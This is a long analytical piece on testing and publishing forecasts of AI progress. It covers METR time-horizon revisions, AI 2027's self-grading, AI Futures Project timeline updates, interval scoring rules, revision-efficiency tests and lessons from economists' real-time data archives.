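One very simple method is to measure the growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (March 2023) to the newest record model and assume that the doubling time it implies will continue. The table applies this method at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to forecast the horizon of GPT-5, and at the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to forecast that of Claude Opus 4.5. It shows each test with METR's original estimates and again with the corrected ones from January 2026.

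| Forecast | Data | Doubling time | Forecast horizon | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from February 2025 | Original | 211 days | 96 minutes | 138 minutes | 0.5 too low |
| GPT-5, from February 2025 | Corrected | 174 days | 115 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.9 too low |
| Opus 4.5, from August 2025 | Original | 188 days | 206 minutes | 289 minutes | 0.5 too low |
| Opus 4.5, from August 2025 | Corrected | 148 days | 357 minutes | 320 minutes | 0.2 too high |

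On the original data, both forecasts were too low by the same amount, which suggests the method lags behind an accelerating trend. On the corrected data, one was too high and the other too low, which looks more like noise.

The rows with corrected data are a pseudo-real-time test, like the economists' intermediate estimates, because they use values that nobody had at the time. The rows with the original data come much closer to a true real-time test, which uses the vintage from each past date. They still differ from one because METR published each horizon some time after the model's release.

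The forecaster also has to choose which version of the outcome to score the forecast against. The February forecast of 96 minutes was half a doubling below METR's original figure for GPT-5, but 1.2 doublings below the corrected one. Either choice is defensible if the forecaster makes it in advance.

Most back-tests of AI trends are pseudo-real-time, meaning they leave out later data points but use today's values for the earlier ones. Epoch's expanding-window comparison of eight curves, for example, used the scores as they stood in 2026. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 technology forecasts are also pseudo-real-time. Moss, Fithian and Nguyen held out some of METR's data to test how well a model described results left out of its fit, which is easier than forecasting a later year. METR's horizons have two vintages, which allow only a few real-time tests like the one above.

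### What a dozen forecasts can prove

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. Sound 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes in the long run.

A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain 8 of 12 outcomes could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. If the twelve forecasts are independent, well-calibrated intervals would contain 9.6 outcomes on average, and between 8 and 12 of them 93% of the time. Intervals that are far too narrow, and really contain only 60% of outcomes, would still contain 8 or more of the twelve 44% of the time.

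Overlap makes this much worse. Suppose the forecaster looks twelve months ahead and repeats the exercise every month for a year. If the series follows a random walk, the error of each forecast is the sum of twelve monthly shocks, and forecasts made k months apart share 12 − k of them. Their errors therefore have a correlation of (12 − k)/12. The variance of the average error, as a fraction of the variance of a single error, is

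(1/144) × [12 + 2 × (11² + 10² + … + 1²)/12] = 0.67

For twelve independent forecasts, the fraction would be 1/12, or 0.08. The twelve overlapping forecasts give only as much information about the method's average error as one and a half independent ones would, because together they depend on only 23 months of events. Similarly, anyone who projected training compute from OpenAI's 2018 trend was wrong every year up to GPT-4, but for the same reason each time, so those errors count as a single failure.

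Testing a method on more series helps more than testing it from more dates, provided the same shocks don't affect all the series. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies. AI capability offers fewer independent series, because time horizons, the ECI and most benchmarks measure largely the same models.

### Scoring an interval

A forecaster can also game coverage. For example, four intervals from zero to infinity and one so narrow that it misses the outcome give 80% coverage but no information. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

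The interval score is a proper rule for a range with lower end l and upper end u:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

Here α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the range, half on each side, and a lower score is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, and each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds 10 to the score. For a 60% interval, α is 0.4, and each unit adds 5.

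The rule is proper because of how these two penalties balance. Raising the upper end of a 60% interval by a small amount always adds that amount to the penalty for width, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by five times as much if the outcome lies above the upper end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected total penalty as long as the forecaster gives more than a one-in-five chance to an outcome above the upper end. The expected total is lowest when the upper end is the forecaster's true 80th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the lower end is their true 20th percentile.

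In January 2026, Cotra gave a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The table compares the scores, in doublings, of this interval and a hypothetical one of 10 to 160 hours.

| Horizon at the end of the year | Score for 15 to 40 hours | Score for 10 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 60 hours | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 hours | 8.0 | 4.0 |

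For an outcome of 100 hours, the width of Cotra's interval adds log₂(40/15), or 1.4, to its score. The outcome is log₂(100/40), or 1.3 doublings, above the interval, which adds five times that distance. The rival's range is almost three times as wide, so it scores much worse than Cotra's if the outcome is near the middle of Cotra's range and better if the outcome is well above it.

### Forecasts that people published

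A dated, published forecast tests a method in real time because nobody can adjust it afterwards. Few such forecasts about AI have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

The table collects some of the best-documented forecasts. The earliest come from an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered. The AI Futures Project, a group whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

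| Date | Forecast | Stated range or probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Survey median: best FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 | None | 40.7% |
| Late 2024 | Survey median: $16 billion combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | None | $30.4 billion |
| March 2025 | METR: time horizon of one working month | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Open |
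| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | None | 74.5% |
| January 2026 | Cotra: longest horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 15 to 40 hours (60%) | Open; Cotra expected over 100 hours within weeks |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Medians | Open |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's model: AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7 times in November 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR's report |

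The survey's forecasters did well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The medians were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench (1.1 forecast, 1.13 achieved). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved), and too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks (62% forecast, 82% achieved).

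The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave forecasters an outdated baseline. The baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. The old figure therefore explains roughly a fifth of the miss, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch also revised an outcome after publishing its analysis, raising the result for OSWorld, a test of using a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6%. This doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%.

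The questions also depended on the same few companies and models, so they were not independent tests. Cotra, who came third, was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, according to a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer but cruder record. Its graders counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. These counts can't show whether the forecasts were well calibrated without a probability for each one. A 48% hit rate would indicate good calibration if the forecasts were made with 50% confidence, but severe overconfidence if they were made with 90%.

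### METR's projection and Cotra's correction

The dates METR forecast for month-long tasks are still in the future, so we can't test them yet, but we can test the growth rate behind them. METR assumed a doubling time of seven months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025, that rate gives about three hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that month. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the projection.

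The faster trend since 2024, which METR had distrusted because it rested on so few models, gave a better forecast. METR put it at one doubling every three to five months, according to the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Starting from the same one-hour horizon, that rate gives 5 to 14 hours for February 2026. The short window forecast better than the long one here but failed badly in OpenAI's 2018 compute projection, so these cases don't show that either window length is better in general.

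Within weeks, Cotra raised the forecast, even though its median had already allowed for some acceleration. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra explained that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, compared with the old 80th percentile of 40 hours.

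Cotra also expected that METR would struggle to build tasks that could measure such horizons, so the forecast might never resolve. METR's November update may help. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, Cotra's January forecast clearly underestimated progress, but it is unclear what interval score it would receive.

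### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year and explains why, so its revisions are the best public record of how AI forecasters update. In December 2025 the group's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of this change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

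The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. It cut the assumed doubling time of the METR horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The group explained that METR's corrected data showed a faster trend, new models had stayed on that trend, and further analysis of the older points supported it. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The faster doubling time does not account for the whole shift, because Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

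In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they stopped relying on time horizons alone. They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's November report on Anthropic to imply that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expected 2027 to bring a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

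The model's 4% looks like a clear failure, but the outcome is itself an uncertain estimate. If the true total speed-up is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the event given a 4% chance did not happen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, forecasting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The December 2025 revision now looks like a change in the wrong direction, since it lowered the quantity that METR later found to be high.

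### How *AI 2027* graded itself

The group also scores its own scenario with a method anyone could copy. For each quantity, it divides the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate. A result of 1 means that progress is happening at the predicted rate.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred the 65% figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative about the pace of progress than capabilities are.

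Measured by METR's 80% time horizon, AI progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The first ratio is a better measure of the model, but a real-time test of the published forecast has to use the second, because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it had also dropped the older predictions from its list, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had expected a gain of 13 points and the best model gained 2.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping that prediction.

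Critics objected that the average hides the most important number. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's contribution to research speed was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Someone on the *AI 2027* side replied that frontier companies' revenue, at 80% of the prediction when graded, had since overtaken the prediction. By November the group estimated, from its reading of METR's report, that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. That effect had gone from far behind to ahead within a year, so it was hard to measure at both dates, and a single percentage for the whole scenario can't convey that.

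### Do the revisions follow a pattern?

Waiting for outcomes takes years. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test in 1987 that uses only the forecasts. It applies to successive forecasts of one fixed event, such as the arrival of a particular capability by the end of 2027. A forecaster who uses all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any such prediction should already be in the current forecast. In symbols, if pₜ is the probability given at time t,

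E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at t] = pₜ

The same holds for the mean of a quantity. Revisions should therefore average zero, and the last one should not help predict the next.

Suppose new evidence justifies raising a probability from 20% to 60%, but a cautious forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each quarter. The forecaster publishes 40%, 50% and 55%, so the revisions are +20, +10 and +5 points, and the later ones are predictable from the first. Regressing each revision on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.5. An efficient forecaster's coefficient would be zero, and a positive one indicates slow updating.

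AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which allow a rough version of this test. The forecasters define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from the April update.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
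|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Counting every recorded change up to November 2026, including those between these dates, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. He reversed direction twice in ten opportunities. If each change were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three times. Two or fewer reversals in his nine opportunities would happen about 9% of the time. Both forecasters seem to have updated slowly, whether they were moving earlier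 or later.

Informal evidence points the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 exceeded the author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 did too, even after the author had adjusted for the earlier surprise. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that many of November's revisions were people "fixing their failure to update previously".

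Still, Nordhaus's argument covers means and probabilities, and these forecasts are medians. The median of a skewed distribution can drift even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, so the mean waiting time is 10 years and the median 6.9. If a year passes without AGI, both dates move a full year later. The 9.5% chance that AGI arrives during the year exactly offsets this shift in the mean but not in the median, which moves later by an average of 0.3 years a year. AGI has not arrived, so the record includes only the cases in which waiting pushes the dates later. This could explain some of the later dates in 2025, but not the moves to earlier dates. Skew also affects how forecasters expect their uncertainty to change. In an exchange with a reader, the AI Futures Project expected its uncertainty to shrink on average, but to grow if progress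 looked slow, since the probability would then spread over more distant years.

A correct probability forecast can also move in the same direction for a long time. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month and the deadline is a year away. The probability that it happens by the deadline is 21.5%. After a month without the event it is 19.9%, and it keeps falling a little with each such month. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances these declines on average, but in most cases the event doesn't happen before the deadline, so the probability only falls.

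The two series are not independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and both pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The two series are also not independent of other forecasters. METR's November report was the most influential new evidence behind that month's alarm, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so a dozen people who revised their dates after reading it would provide closer to one observation than twelve.

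The forecasts being compared must also predict the same event, and these did not quite do so. Kokotajlo's figure for late 2020 was for a "point of no return" for humanity, not AGI. In August 2026 the group redefined its forecasts as conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, which excludes a deliberate slowdown and so tends to make the dates earlier. Newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared the most likely year from April 2025 with a median from the new model and reported a large delay. In a distribution skewed toward later years, the most likely year comes well before the median, so the two dates would differ even if nobody had changed their mind.

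Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement strengthens the signal. The agreement does suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late. But if forecasters could have predicted the direction of the revisions, they should have revised sooner, and if they couldn't, past revisions are no reason to expect more in the same direction. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds held one year apart. Changing the wording of a survey question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so a single jump of that size is weak evidence.

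### When the outcome is real work

Each of these tests relies on the assumption that people agree on what was forecast. Ramez Naam challenged that assumption in November 2026 in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compared the projections with data OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs on tasks inside the companies. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, Naam found that models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI at an 80% success rate. Horizons projected from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times too long.

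Naam concedes that METR and *AI 2027* had expected a gap. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. These differences support the reply that the two series measure different quantities. If the time horizon on real tasks were always shorter by a fixed factor, its doubling time would be the same.

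Some of the 33-fold gap could also come from the projection. Naam used a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. That rule gives an 80% horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI's model, while the longest METR had measured in the chart Naam used was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which a fixed factor can't explain. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. This is the stronger part of the objection, but the evidence for it is limited. METR's trend of one doubling every 131 days implies less than one doubling over those four months, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November releases. The mix of tasks may also have shifted. If engineers give a better model vaguer and harder work, its success rate on tasks of a given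 length can stay flat while the model improves.

Other evidence shows a difference between the two kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, even as scores on checkable tasks kept rising. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

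METR's projection was about tasks like METR's, so an outcome on OpenAI's internal tasks can't refute it. That defense doesn't apply to forecasts that use METR's trend to predict when AI will replace software engineers or researchers, as the AI Futures Project's first model did. Those forecasts have to convert benchmark hours into real work, and a back-test has to include the error in that conversion.

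## Publishing a forecast and its revisions

Readers also convert benchmark hours into real work, often without noticing. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described three groups that drew large conclusions from METR's time horizon chart. Technology optimists thought it meant that human-level AI was close, some people worried about AI safety saw it as evidence of a coming catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. Publishing a few plain facts with the forecast makes common misreadings less likely.

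### What readers need to know

A published forecast needs a definition of the event it predicts, including any conditions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecast dates accounted for a deliberate slowdown, and some of its forecasters assumed the opposite of what its documentation implied.

The date of the data matters because corrections don't reach old articles. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of six to nearly 98 hours. METR corrected that estimate less than two weeks after publishing it, which left the article out of date. METR's own page was also partly out of date. In early September 2026, its answer to a reader's question still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the value from the task set that METR had replaced in January.

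A growth rate published without its estimation window looks as if it holds for any period. The post *METR Time Horizons* put "10x/Year" in its headline, which is a doubling time of 110 days. That is between METR's own figures for windows starting in 2023 and in 2024, but someone who sees only the headline can't tell that the rate depends on the starting year.

Readers also need to know the rule for including models in the trend and how many models met it. METR (2026) measured 33 models for version 1.0 of its time horizons, of which 17 set records, and 14 for version 1.1, of which 11 did. Without the rule, readers may mistake missing measurements for a slowdown.

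Stating which curve a forecast uses, and why, keeps readers from mistaking an assumption for a finding. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, for example, METR explains that a flexible curve would describe success rates better than the logistic one. It uses the logistic curve because it has too few tasks to fit many more parameters, wanted a method people could easily understand, and has to run about 300,000 fits each time. Since these reasons are practical, readers can see that the logistic shape is not a discovery about AI.

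Readers can misunderstand which uncertainty an interval describes. The range of 6 to 98 hours reflects only METR's sampling of tasks and attempts, but Aigazine explained it as a sign of how variable sustained AI work can be. Readers also confuse a confidence interval for the trend line with a prediction interval for the next model. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects in scientific findings* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested the same confusion in experiments. People who saw a confidence interval for an average overestimated how much a treatment would help and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw a prediction interval for individual results.

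An interval should also come with a list of what it leaves out. METR's March 2026 note lists its omissions and their sizes, and the table gives the main ones for recent models' 50% horizons.

| Source of uncertainty | Does the interval include it? | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
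| Noise in the human times | No | About 30% lower, but possibly 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out public tasks | No | Usually 5% to 10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

Most of the omitted effects lower the estimate. Widening the interval in both directions would hide that, so a publisher should give the direction and size of each omission's effect. The size depends on how the analyst treats the error. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' intervals by only 14% if the errors differ from task to task.

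Finally, readers need the results that the closest alternative modeling choices give. Lifland and colleagues reported these in November 2026 for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Their main model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's findings about Anthropic, gave a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it accounted for uncertainty in its parameters, and extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028. The spread of more than a year is useful to readers, but the methods are less independent than they look because most of them rely on evidence about Anthropic.

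### Archives and revision triangles

Economists have had to deal with revised data for much longer, and two Federal Reserve banks keep public archives of it. The Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists contains vintages of the main US series going back to November 1965. ALFRED, run by the St. Louis Fed, lets users download a series as it stood on a chosen past date. Anyone can therefore repeat an old forecast with the data its author had.

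The usual layout for such data is a revision triangle, with one row per quantity and one column per vintage. Rows for newer quantities start further to the right, so the empty cells form a triangle. METR's published horizons, in minutes, are a small example.

| Model and release date | 19 December 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
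| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 121 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | | | 870 |

Each row shows the revisions to one model's horizon, and each column shows the dataset a forecaster could have used on that date. METR's March correction would add a fourth column with new values for every model, including 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.

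A common mistake is to collect horizons from news stories, which usually report the first published value for each model. These are the leftmost numbers in each row of the triangle. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, they imply a doubling time of 144 days. The last column implies 133 days for the same two models because both were measured on the new tasks.

Economists sometimes mix data vintages on purpose. In *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting*, Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003) advised forecasters to fit their equations to the figures available at each past date, because the newest figures they forecast from will be just as preliminary. That advice suits revisions that come from better information about the same quantity. Most of METR's January revision came from a change in the tasks, so a forecaster should take all the time horizons from one vintage.

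### Forecasts as distributions

The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996. A fan chart shows a forecast as shaded bands instead of a single line. The bands widen with time and are darkest where the outcome is most likely, and together they cover 90% of the probability. The Bank's chart for GDP growth also had a fan over past quarters, because the official figures for those quarters could still change. A chart of AI trends with the same feature would show readers that the newest measurements are provisional too.

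Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop fan charts. He judged that they had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly.

In *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a discussion paper from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, Mitchell argued that statisticians should publish an interval or a full distribution with every real-time estimate of the output gap. A real-time estimate is a kind of forecast, because it predicts the final estimate. If the final value falls inside the published range, a large revision is no surprise and need not have misled anyone. Mitchell also wanted statisticians to allow for error in the model's parameters and later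 check the distributions against the outcomes.

When Mitchell checked estimates for the euro area, the point estimates and the stated measures of uncertainty were both sometimes unreliable. A publisher therefore has to publish intervals and keep the old ones, so that someone can later count how many outcomes they contained.

### What AI publishers do now

METR comes closest to keeping an archive like those economists keep. Its time horizon page has a dated log of updates and shows the version 1.0 estimates beside version 1.1. It also links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to rework the estimates. METR puts its warning about values above 16 hours on the chart itself. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put a similar warning in their title.

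The log has gaps, however. In early September it had 17 entries, nearly all for new models. It had no entry for 29 January 2026, when METR replaced the task set, although the page links to that announcement elsewhere. The entry for 3 March records a regularization mistake "that affected our measurements" but doesn't give the size of the effect. The page also doesn't list the successive doubling times METR has published, which are the numbers most forecasters use.

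A percentage can also be ambiguous about what it measures. METR described the January change as 20% more rapid progress. The post-2023 doubling time fell by 21%, but the growth rate, its inverse, rose by 26%.

Epoch AI publishes short findings, each with a date and authors, so the list is a kind of archive. Its entry for 16 September 2026 still gives GPT-6 Astra the score that Epoch has since revised. Old entries should stay as they were, as long as readers can find the newer figure. The October entry on chip sales avoids the ambiguity of January's by putting the word "new" before "computing capacity". Its summary gives the window but no interval, and it doesn't refer to January's estimate, so readers who see both headlines have to work out how they are connected.

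The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in the most detail. In August it listed changes to the model, the parameters, the code and the definition of the forecast under separate headings, and it charted the effect of one modelling change on its own. The forecasters also separate the model's results from their own beliefs. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for undiscovered errors in the model. The group disclosed that Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified model before choosing its inputs, which the others had tried to avoid doing.

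The AI Futures Project often doesn't say how much each reason changed its forecast. Its April update gave a numbered list of reasons for its earlier dates but left out how many months each one contributed. A reader who rejects one reason can't work out what the date would be without it.

Such a breakdown can be short. In the January forecast, Cotra explained that the median was the long-run trend's figure plus an allowance for faster growth, so anyone who doubted the speed-up could use the trend's figure instead.

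The AI Futures Project also handles corrections to old posts well. Its February grading of *AI 2027* gave a pace of 65%. It later added a note giving a pace of about 75% as of July, and left the original figure in place above the note. By contrast, Moss marked the post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* as updated after withdrawing part of the argument, but the full title still includes the claim that METR's 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off".

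### Evidence that readers can't see

Some forecasts now depend on data that the publisher isn't free to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help competitors.

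With these rules, readers know where the hidden evidence is but still can't check it, and METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Others may drop the uncertainty when they reuse the result. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues derived a single figure of 1.7 from this guess and matched their model to it. If the 80% share held across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be between 1.2 and 2.6 times.

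A forecaster who relies on evidence that readers can't see can publish two dates, one that uses the evidence and one that doesn't. The AI Futures Project nearly did this by accident, because it published its August forecast less than three months before METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028. The new date is 2027, and most of the difference comes from the weight the group gives to METR's partly redacted report.

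### Splitting a revision into its causes

Suppose that in mid-January 2026 a forecaster published a date for the 167-hour milestone, then published a new date after METR's March correction. Both forecasts extrapolate from the record model using the post-2023 doubling time. The forecaster can get from the old date to the new one by changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Starting point | Doubling time | Milestone date | Change |
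|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (January forecast) | Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes | 165 days | March 2028 | |
| New task set | Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes | 131 days | September 2027 | 193 days earlier |
| New model | Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours | 131 days | May 2027 | 116 days earlier |
| Corrected regularization | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | 131 days | June 2027 | 36 days later |

The forecast date moved nine months earlier, and the largest part of that shift came from a change of method. Readers given only the new date would have credited the whole shift to Opus 4.6.

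Opus 4.6 moved the forecast date by the amount it was ahead of the trend. On the trend line through Opus 4.5, the record would have reached about 7.8 hours by the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of 14.5 hours was 0.89 doublings above that, which is 116 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A model exactly on the trend would not have moved the date, however high its score.

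As with METR's change of software, the breakdown depends on the order of the steps. If the forecaster adds Opus 4.6 before replacing the task set, the model accounts for 189 days and the task set for 120. METR never measured Opus 4.6 on the old tasks, so this order has to use its horizon from the new ones. The table follows the order in which the changes became public, which is easy to explain. Averaging the two orders gives about five months for each cause and doesn't favour either order. The forecaster should pick one rule and use it consistently.

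The table doesn't include a refit of the trend line. METR published the 131-day figure before its correction and before it measured Opus 4.6, so a refit would add another row. The "new task set" row also includes some corrected data, because METR changed 53 old tasks when it added new ones. When the causes of a revision can't be separated, a combined label is more accurate than a guess at how much each contributed.

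### A filled-in report

A forecaster could fit all this into about 150 words. This example uses the window from 2023 and the interval calculated earlier for a trend whose shocks accumulate.

> The forecast on 31 March 2026 is that METR's 50% time horizon will probably reach 167 hours, a working month, around June 2027, with an 80% prediction interval from December 2026 to July 2028. It uses record models since 2023 from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, as corrected on 3 March 2026. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and assumes a constant doubling time of 131 days, with random quarterly shocks of half a doubling. The interval leaves out errors in Opus 4.6's horizon (5.3 to 66 hours) and in the human working times, and any lasting change of pace. METR's current tasks cannot confirm the milestone, because the longest take people about 30 hours. Fitting the trend to data from 2024 onward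 gives January 2027, and fitting it from 2019 gives February 2028. Since January the forecast date has moved nine months earlier, because METR's new task set moved it six months earlier, Opus 4.6 moved it four months earlier, and correcting an error moved it one month later. The next update is due on 30 June 2026.

A forecaster who mixed the three windows would give the same central date with a wider interval and would need to break down the revision for all three.

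### At every release or on a schedule

METR updates its horizons whenever it measures a new model. This is right for data, since publishing a measurement late helps nobody. But a forecaster who updates only when a record is broken never publishes during a lull. In late August 2026, for example, Epoch's capability record was below its trend line, which a scheduled update would have reported.

A fixed schedule prevents this, but it's hard to keep. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but other work delayed the second-quarter one until August. It published the next update only five days after METR's report on Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. On thezvi, Mowshowitz criticized the wider rush of revisions and asked whether forecasters were really so sensitive to the exact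 points on one graph.

The forecasters had reason to publish quickly, because they believed that the evidence called for an urgent pause in AI development, and waiting until the end of the year would have delayed publication by seven weeks. But publishing quickly makes it more likely that an error spreads before anyone finds it. Waiting also wouldn't catch every error. METR's regularization mistake predated its estimate for Opus 4.6, so spending a few more weeks on that model might not have revealed it.

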